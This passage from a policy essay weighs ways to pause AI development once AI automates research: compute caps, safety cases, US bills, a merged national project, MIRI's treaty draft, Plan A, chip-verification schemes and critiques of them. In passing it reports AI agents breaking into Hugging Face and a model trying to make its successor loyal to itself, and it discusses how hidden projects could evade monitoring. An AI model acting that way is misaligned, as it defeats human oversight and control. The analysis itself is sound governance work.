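In their example, the cap would remove about three quarters of the company's research compute. But because the cap is a percentage, the company could use more compute for research as it bought more chips. If its total compute doubled every year, its research compute would return to the original level in about two years, unless the regulator kept lowering the cap.

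A cap of zero is close to a full pause. In the AI Futures Project's simplest version, companies would have to spend all their compute on serving customers, leaving none for training. They might still prepare training data in advance and could find more efficient ways to run existing models, which would add to the overhang. Companies would also have to stop training on customers' data and stop buying AI-generated data. Otherwise a company could pay a friendly "customer" to do its research.

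Some versions also require companies to spend a minimum share on safety research. Auditors would struggle to enforce this, because much research improves both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project would instead make companies publish nearly all the code and results from this work. A company that used its safety share to make its models more capable would then be funding research that helped its competitors. The minimum might start at 5 per cent and rise to 25 per cent once the system worked.

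The think tank IFP proposes first setting a threshold by specifying which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed it, the government would give them incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as new applications of existing AI. This is closer to the pause described in the argument for consolidation, though incentives are weaker than an order to stop.

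### Permission that depends on safety

The government could also require companies to get permission before they go ahead. A company would submit a safety case for its new model, and outside auditors would examine the case. If they found it unconvincing, the company would have to stop until it had met their objections. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* describes a version in which only training runs above a certain size need permission, and trusted companies that accept oversight can get it.

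The AI Futures Project has also proposed a limit on risk itself. Several independent assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the chance that a company's work would lead to an irreversible disaster over a given period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to stay below a limit. In the group's example, the limit averages about 1 per cent a month for each of three companies. At that level, the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster within 18 months is about 42 per cent. A risk of 1 per cent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, while American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

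Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model's training or use when its capabilities have advanced further than its safety and security. In his November essay, he argues that the risk depends heavily on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it is willing or required to hold the model back. On that view, it makes sense to stop dangerous models and let careful work continue, rather than cap compute, which would slow a careful company as much as a careless one.

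The AI Futures Project accepts some of this. It agrees that a company needs to stop using a model caught trying to make its successor loyal to itself, and that slowing research won't achieve this. The group also concedes that a constant cap gains most of its time early, while models are fairly weak. Time would be more useful later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety. In August the group called a well-run limit on risk its best guess at the ideal system.

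By November the group was arguing against making safety cases the main tool for now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) says that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to approve, and companies might carry on much as before with official approval. Westover also thinks such a system may act too late, because it would first test whether companies can stop when danger is already close. It also does nothing about research that foreign spies could steal before anyone builds a dangerous model.

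If nobody can write a convincing safety case, a strict regulator would refuse every application, which would result in a pause. Westover's objection therefore depends on regulators giving in. That seems likely enough, since NASA's managers reversed the burden of proof in one evening with much less money at stake. A cap is easier to defend because auditors can compare a company's figure with the limit, although companies would certainly lobby over where to set it.

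Lifland thinks caps are about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. He would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect as AI does more of the work. If one were much easier to pass, he would support that one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A regulator can't enforce any of these rules using only what companies choose to publish. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, roughly the access its own employees have. The team would check that the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. He compared the team to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

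A waiting period would require evaluators to inspect records of what the newest model had been doing, and a cap would require them to check how computing power had been used. A permission system would give them the hardest job, because they would have to judge whether a model was safe.

They would also need to know about all of a company's chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that a company could get round almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. This applies even to a waiting period, which doesn't mention compute. An evaluator might read every record from one data centre and find nothing wrong while the new model was writing training code in another.

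Anthropic gives its evaluators access voluntarily, so it could presumably withdraw that access. Senator Adam Schiff wants a law requiring every company to have independent monitors (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026), and in September a group of campaign organisations called for compulsory audits in a letter published by ARI (2026). The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor can discover that a company has crossed a threshold, but somebody else needs the power to make the company stop.

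### The bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law giving anyone that power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, comes closest to authorising a pause at the automated-research threshold. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or restrict the "inputs" to development, presumably including compute. It could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude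 that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Most of these measures would take effect 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, but Lifland's group expects fully automated research in 2027. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but the sponsors describe this as a targeted power for "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A company whose AI had just started doing all its research but hadn't yet harmed anyone would have a good chance of persuading a judge that the danger was not immediate.

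Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. This would give the government's informal control over releases a firm legal basis. But a company could comply and still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

The revised FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards, and like the MONITOR Act it doesn't directly limit the speed of development. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version, called it essentially a "visibility bill" with an emergency power attached. That version, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition suits a model that helps someone make a weapon, but it is harder to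 apply to research that has become too fast for people to follow.

Anthropic used similar figures in a draft bill that leaked in October. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it threatened harm on that scale (TechSpot, 2026, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei's proposals six weeks later were stronger, but the episode shows that a company can support regulation in general and still try to weaken the part that could stop it.

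Two narrower bills would help with the practical side of a pause. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have CAISI track how much AI research is done by AI itself. CAISI could ask companies for figures on work completed without human review, which would help officials recognize the threshold.

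Such a law is unlikely to pass quickly. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

The AI Futures Project thought in August that the government could already make companies slow down, with little preparation. An anonymous commenter on the group's blog disagreed, arguing that officials would be using the Defense Production Act to make data centres produce less, when it was written to make factories produce more. Writing a formal rule often takes 12 to 24 months, and a single judge could then suspend it. The comment carries little authority, but the White House has no specific power to block releases, which makes the group's confidence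 look optimistic.

### Why the companies can't simply agree

An agreement between companies could start much sooner than a law. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how one might work. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and tells the others, who pause related work too. The developers then study the danger, add safeguards, and resume only when they have met agreed safety conditions.

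Alaga and Schuett considered four versions of a scheme in which AI companies would pause if a model failed certain tests. Companies could take part voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, or hire the same auditor and promise to stop if any of their models failed its tests. In the fourth version, the law would require companies to run the tests and pause. Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme was promising but warned that it could break antitrust law.

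American law is especially strict about agreements between competitors to limit output, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Courts are more tolerant of shared technical standards, so companies would probably face less legal risk in agreeing on how to test a model than in agreeing to delay one.

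On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' public support for slowing AI development amounts to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The subscribers may well lose, since several chief executives can hold the same opinion without agreeing on anything. But the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even legitimate discussions.

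In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views on the question in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, the companies would know which discussions officials were likely to tolerate, but customers could still sue and, if they won an antitrust case, collect three times their losses.

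A law requiring each company to stop avoids this problem, because the companies don't have to promise each other anything. They may also lobby together for such a law. Antitrust law also restricts mergers between leading competitors, so a merger would probably need help from Congress or the administration.

### What a merger would still add

A regulator with powers like those in the SAFE AI draft could therefore stop several companies at the same threshold, without a single project. The companies could stay paused for as long as the American lead over China lasted. Neither these powers nor a single project exists yet.

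Once both were in place, the single project would be able to stop faster than the companies. Its director could halt all work in an afternoon, whereas a company could challenge a regulator's order in court, and a judge might suspend the order for weeks while research continued. Emergency powers would reduce this difference but not remove it.

Companies under a legal limit would also keep competing within it. Each would look for research methods that need less compute and argue that borderline work was about safety. Researchers in a merged project would have less reason to do either, because they would have no domestic competitor to beat. But a company that suspects its rival of cheating has a strong reason to tell the regulator, and a merged project would have no such rival to report it.

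A legal limit is much easier to reverse than a merger. A regulator could raise a cap from 15 to 20 per cent within days, while dividing a merged project's staff, chips and models among new companies might take years. Easy reversal is useful if the danger turns out to be smaller than feared, but it also lets a new administration abandon a pause that is still needed.

The limit would probably also cost the government less than taking over the companies. The Constitution would require the government to pay the owners for a takeover, but it can usually restrict a dangerous activity without compensation. Companies under the limit could also earn money by selling the computing power they were no longer allowed to use for research.

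A common cap on several companies would leave power more widely spread than a merger would. The AI Futures Project notes that officials can't easily use a cap to punish one company, because it applies to all of them equally. A permission system gives officials more room for favouritism. In August, five Democratic senators were already pressing the administration over its unpredictable reviews of new models (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

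A merger would reduce the number of places where something could go wrong. If one project replaced three companies and kept to the same risk limit of 1 per cent a month, the chance of a disaster over 18 months would fall from about 42 to 17 per cent. But a regulator could achieve the same reduction by cutting each company's limit to a third of a per cent. The merged project might also find it harder to stay within its limit if it did as much research as the three companies combined.

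A merger's clearest advantage is that it would pool American compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America could slow down without falling behind because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and considers the objection that China might pool its compute while America couldn't. Suppose three American companies share the American total equally and each spends 15 per cent of its compute on research, the most a regulator allows, while a single Chinese project spends 64 per cent. Each American company would have about 30 per cent less research compute than the Chinese project. A merged American project under the same cap would have about twice as much as the Chinese one, so it could slow down for longer before it risked falling behind. A regulator could make up some of the difference by letting the companies share their research, or by raising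 the cap as China got closer.

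## Studies of a pause agreed between countries

A pause by the United States alone would last only until a developer elsewhere caught up, no matter how the pause was organised. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that an American halt might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If only the United States and China stopped, they expected the next developer to catch up in a couple of years. A longer pause needs an agreement between countries and some way for each to check that the others are keeping to it.

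Two groups have worked out such an agreement in detail. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would stop AI progress well short of the threshold. The AI Futures Project would let progress continue under a shared limit and stop it at about the level of the best human experts.

### A ban on larger models

The MIRI draft would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 calculations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models, but could train them further with at most 10^23 calculations. These limits are low enough that nobody could lawfully retrain the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 from scratch, which took about 4 × 10^24 calculations.

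Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored building. This rule helps enforce the limits on training. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion calculations a second, so an unmonitored cluster of 16 running at full speed would reach the lower limit of 10^22 calculations in about a week, but would need two years to reach the higher limit of 10^24. Real training is slower, so both would take longer.

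Like MAGIC's limit, both of these limits would have to fall as software improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three every year. After four years at that rate, a run at an unchanged legal limit would produce a model that would have needed 81 times as much computing at the start. Eventually, regulators would have to monitor home computers. A single discovery can also bring as large a reduction as several ordinary improvements. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven.

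For this reason the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or make the agreement harder to check. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, and governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Monitored training runs could use only techniques on an approved list, so an inspector who found an unfamiliar one would have evidence of forbidden research.

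A council made up at first of the United States and China would run the agreement, and it could change nothing unless both agreed, so the limits would stay in force by default. A president who lost patience with the pause could break the agreement but couldn't lift the limits alone. Because the council also approves inspections of suspicious sites, the same rule might let either government block one on its own territory. The draft also lets each country rely on its own satellites and spies. If a country was caught cheating or refused to join, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its AI work by other means.

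In November 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed that countries pause before AI reaches a critical threshold, because nobody can reliably predict when it will. Once a system can automate research, they argued, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train next, and the system might discover algorithms that make up for a restricted supply of chips. AI has since taken over much of the research at the leading companies, so governments that signed a treaty now would already face some of the problem the paper hoped to avoid.

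### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a recommendation written as a story. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the story, the two governments begin by taking joint control of the supply of new chips, tracking down the existing ones, and moving nearly all of them to data centres that the other side can inspect.

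The countries then agree on a ceiling for AI capability and raise it together. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek continue to train models and sell access to them. In the mid-2030s everyone stops advancing AI once it is about as good as the best human experts, then spends years using it to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explained the plan to Rodriguez and Cox (2026) for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. The deal should gain time, make companies publish their AI research, and let other companies and countries catch up with the leaders. It should also be reversible, so that if it fails, the world returns to roughly where it was. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries could see what those companies were doing.

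This is close to the opposite of consolidation, because the number of frontier developers would grow during the pause. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group's reply to a critic who had worked for the British government, stresses that no central planner would choose a safety method for everyone. Regulators would ban the most dangerous kinds of research and leave companies to try different approaches.

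Under Plan A, compute keeps growing while regulators hold back improvements in software. The group has two main reasons. A secret project can copy an algorithm but not a hundred thousand chips. And a very large model that reasons in ordinary written language is probably easier to supervise than a small one made efficient by reasoning in a form people can't read.

Breaking the deal becomes dangerous as compute grows, so the plan includes a threat, which the group calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop running without regular encrypted messages from the other. If one government cheated, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres.

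The plan has much less detail on how the two governments would settle an ordinary disagreement. If American officials thought a new Chinese training method was too dangerous and Chinese officials thought it was a harmless improvement, the two sides would have to bargain. Each would know that the other could wreck a large part of its economy. Both governments would probably want the steps between a complaint and an air strike spelled out before they signed.

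Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimate a 5 to 20 per cent chance that governments adopt something like Plan A. Even if governments do, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent.

### Finding the chips

Nearly every proposal for checking an AI agreement starts with hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, because frontier AI requires it. Governments can control where AI chips go, change how they work, or both.

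Kokotajlo says that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. These are hard to hide, since some use as much electricity as a power station produces. Investigators could trace many of the remaining chips through sales records, because only a few companies design advanced chips and only a few factories make them. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

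The AI Futures Project also estimated how much compute China could hide if it started diverting chips a year before the deal. A commenter under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that, with 80 per cent confidence, China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute before the United States had unambiguous evidence. The median was the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, though that figure doesn't account for the chance of discovery.

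In the scenario, China has about 8 per cent of the world's AI compute when the deal begins. Hiding 1.4 per cent of the world total would therefore mean hiding as much as a sixth of China's compute, or smuggling in the equivalent from abroad. The 98.5 per cent figure does not guarantee that American inspectors would see nearly all of China's chips.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who have found a data centre still have to tell whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model. An earlier MIRI study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), concentrates on the size of training runs, which it uses as a stand-in for danger because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to verify that a model is safe. According to the study, physical inspections could start at once if governments let inspectors into the data centres.

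They might well refuse, since an inspector could learn military or commercial secrets. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way round this:

1. Engineers attach a device called a network tap to every wire that carries information between the data centre and the outside world.
2. The tap turns the passing data into a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash, and any later change to the data would produce a different hash.
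3. An auditor picks some of the hashes and demands the original data behind them.
4. The operator sends that data to a secure facility, which checks that it matches and that the declared work could have produced it.

The last step works because auditors can distinguish serving customers from training a model. If an operator declares exactly which model it is running, auditors can feed in the same questions and should get the same answers. Reproducing a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) takes only about two megabytes of input and little computing. A large training run would exceed the permitted data or computing by a factor of a million or more, so auditors could notice it even with imperfect measurements.

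Engineers have started to build such systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the hardware company's pilot, which uses network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia chips. A rack holds a tiny fraction of the chips in a frontier data centre, and no government is trying to cheat the system in the pilot. Kokotajlo expects the first equipment to cost less than ten billion dollars, and the continuing cost to add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. That is cheap compared with what companies already spend on chips. Time is a bigger obstacle, because the technology would take one or two years to prepare, according to Astral Codex Ten, and research may be fully automated before then.

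Network taps can't monitor a data centre that nobody has declared. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft that sets out another design for rival states, leaves hidden sites out of its scope and suggests that the solutions to them are more political than technical.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) addresses the problem of hidden chips. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection, so Petrie proposes chips that stop unless they have recently received permission to run. Thousands of small security circuits spread through each chip would independently check the permission and block the data if it had expired. A cheat would have to defeat a great many of these circuits. The "continue" messages in Plan A depend on something similar. But manufacturers would have to build the circuits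 into new chips, and the millions of chips already in use don't have them.

### What a hidden project could do

The AI Futures Project thinks a secret project would probably lose. In one version of the scenario, the secret project has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, while lawful projects use about 100 million for research, 200 times as many. Astral Codex Ten reports that a project with the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project gives a secret project a less than 10 per cent chance of both escaping detection and advancing fast enough to win.

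The group that designed the plan made these estimates, and it says its members had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain. Much depends on whether software leaks. Companies would have to publish their research, including methods that regulators forbid them to use, so a secret project could read about those methods and try them. One reader of the group's blog also questioned what counts as winning, since a Chinese government that wanted to slow America down would gain from the deal even if its own secret project failed.

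A stricter pause is safer while everyone obeys it, but it also makes cheating more rewarding, so hidden chips would matter more under the MIRI agreement than under Plan A. The MIRI agreement would make everyone stop at 10^24 calculations, which a hidden stock of 100,000 H100s running at half speed could perform in less than six hours. A secret project that kept going could soon have the most capable model in the world. Under Plan A, the same project would be competing with lawful data centres a thousand times its size.

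### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson, the Forethought researcher, argues that a growing stock of compute could make a failed deal worse than none. He compares Plan A to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* sets out the calculation. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If compute grows by a factor of C during the pause, the explosion speeds up by a factor of

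5^(log₁₀ C).

In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about a hundredfold again by 2040. Suppose the explosion would have lasted a year without a deal.

| Growth in compute before the deal fails | The explosion is faster by a factor of | It lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | about 10 weeks |
| 100 (2033) | 25 | about 2 weeks |
| 10,000 (2040) | about 600 | less than a day |

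Software would make this worse, because a government that broke the deal could immediately use all the published methods that regulators had banned. By then, many more companies and countries would also have the chips and knowledge to start their own intelligence explosion. If one of them might reach superintelligence within a week, the others would be tempted to go first.

The figure for 2040 is probably too high. A commenter under *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some steps take a fixed time however much compute is available, such as waiting a week to see how an experiment turned out. If such waits made up just 1 per cent of the original year, the 2040 explosion would last about four days, while the 2033 one would lengthen only from about 15 days to 18. The general problem remains, since governments would struggle to respond even within 18 days.

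Whether the deal's danger outweighs its benefit depends on what would have happened without it. Davidson says that if the intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, speeding it up can't make matters much worse. If compute shortages would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent, the deal could create a danger that hadn't existed.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent under a deal that holds and 80 per cent under one that fails. If the chance with no deal is 40 per cent, signing reduces the risk as long as the deal is less than about 43 per cent likely to fail. If the chance with no deal is 20 per cent, that limit falls to about 14 per cent. Someone who is fairly optimistic about AI safety should therefore be much harder to persuade, even if they agree with Kokotajlo about everything else.

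### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Davidson raised this problem with the AI Futures Project when he read a draft of the plan. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* notes that the project's answer is the threat to destroy data centres. Kokotajlo says that if everything breaks down, he wants the data centres built since the deal to be destroyed, so that the race resumes with roughly as much compute as before the deal.

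Davidson doubts that this would work, and his first concern is detection. Checks that take several days might be too slow, and a government preparing to cheat could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Inspectors would have better instruments and would be looking for violations, but a week would be half the length of the explosion that Davidson calculates for 2033.

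The victim then has to destroy the chips before the cheating government can defend them or copy its new AI elsewhere. A third power complicates this. If Europe had frontier data centres, some would presumably be within reach of America and others within reach of China. America would have to rely on China to destroy the ones within China's reach, and China and Europe could cheat together.

His greatest doubt is whether leaders would choose to do it. In a nuclear stand-off, fear of retaliation keeps the peace because it stops each side from attacking. Under Plan A, the same fear would let the cheat continue. Suppose America breaks the deal in 2040. If China destroys American data centres, it can expect to lose its own. That would leave it further behind in the race, with a tenth as much compute as America instead of over half as much, because the reserves each country is allowed to keep out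 of reach match what it owned before the deal.

Destroying data centres wouldn't be enough, either, because by the late 2030s robots in Plan A could quickly build new chip factories. The victim would have to destroy the factories and robots too, which Davidson thinks would amount to most of the physical economy. He points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against destroying that much.

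He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the bombing automatically as one possible fix, which would make the threat more believable. But a false alarm could then destroy two economies, and governments would have to trust AI with this decision while they were still trying to find out how far to trust it.

### Limiting hardware instead

Davidson would instead have governments first stop the growth of compute and ban new chip factories, then let AI improve slowly through better software. If that deal failed, far fewer unused chips would be available to speed up the race. He concedes that developers would have to get more out of smaller models, perhaps by letting them reason in ways people can't read, and that better software is more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects.

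He isn't sure which approach is safer, but thinks that limiting hardware leaves governments more options. If smaller models proved impossible to trust, governments could allow more data centres. If they built the data centres first and the monitoring then failed, they would have to demolish enormously valuable property. This seems to be his strongest argument, because it holds even for someone who can't decide between the two plans.

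The group has conceded much to Davidson. *Additional research for Plan A* says that a version of the plan that mainly limits compute could answer his objection and would be easier to enforce. One participant in a discussion of the plan estimated that heavily restricting the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years. According to a reply in the AI Futures Project thread, that approach is among about five that could compete with the published version. The group still worries about secret projects, which gain more from software progress when nobody else has extra chips.

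Another participant would go further and destroy the chip factories and the machines that equip them. The participant thought rebuilding the supply chain would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive a broken deal. Scher and colleagues also estimate a decade or more, though they chose to leave existing chips alone as a compromise. The same participant doubted that regulators could slow software progress by more than half, because they would be arguing over ambiguous research papers while also handling complaints about bias and the environment. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that officials can count. Davidson's plan also needs regulators to control the pace of software progress, which would be easier if researchers had fewer chips for experiments.

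Davidson is still broadly sympathetic to Plan A. He thinks it would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the chance of Chinese domination, his other main worry. He worries about Chinese domination because the plan's openness would let China catch up in software and nearly catch up in compute, making it a much stronger competitor if the race resumed.

### What has happened so far

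No government has agreed to anything like either design. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, shows that many people who build frontier AI see the need for joint restraint, but they can't commit their employers or governments to it.

The incident hotline between the United States and China is a more official but much smaller step. It can keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would be useful if agents like OpenAI's broke into Chinese systems. The hotline doesn't oblige either country to stop anything or to let inspectors in.

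Official Chinese statements now express more worry about advanced AI. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. The essay isn't a negotiating position, and the domestic standards don't limit how capable a model may become. But American officials who assume that China doesn't take the danger seriously now have some evidence to the contrary.

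China might also want a deal out of self-interest. Astral Codex Ten argues that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. This gives Chinese leaders a reason to want a deal only if they agree that they are losing. China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation, so they may expect to catch up and see no reason to open their data centres to American inspectors.

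Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow China while the two governments talked. A domestic pause would then be the first stage of an international one, and negotiators could use the months of American lead to work out a treaty.

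### A treaty or a single project

A single national project could begin such a pause without asking any foreign government, which is its great advantage over a treaty, especially if the threshold arrives in 2027. But its pause could last only months or perhaps a year, while Plan A aims for a decade and the MIRI draft allows for several decades.

The national project's own pause could also create dry tinder. If it paused its software research for eight months while America kept building data centres at the rate in Plan A, compute would nearly triple. By the AI Futures Project's rule, the explosion that followed the pause would be about twice as fast. The project would have gained eight months of safety research but halved the time it had to handle the most dangerous stage. It could avoid this by also stopping work on new data centres, but China would probably keep building its own.

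Neither treaty design requires the companies to merge. Inspectors care where the chips are and how they are used, whoever owns them. Plan A would gather the chips at sites that both countries can watch, making them almost as easy to supervise as a single project's chips. Several companies could still share those sites.

A single project for the whole world would need a treaty at least as demanding as either of these. The MAGIC proposal has the same limit on training as the MIRI draft, and its members would have to find the same hidden chips. They would also have to agree on where to put the project, who would run it, and who could use what it built. The host country might only have to send soldiers to seize the world's best model, whereas a government that broke the MIRI agreement would first have to build a forbidden one.

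Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the ban once there was a joint project under international monitoring and alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving the problems they set themselves. The project would then carefully resume the development that an agreement between separate countries had stopped.
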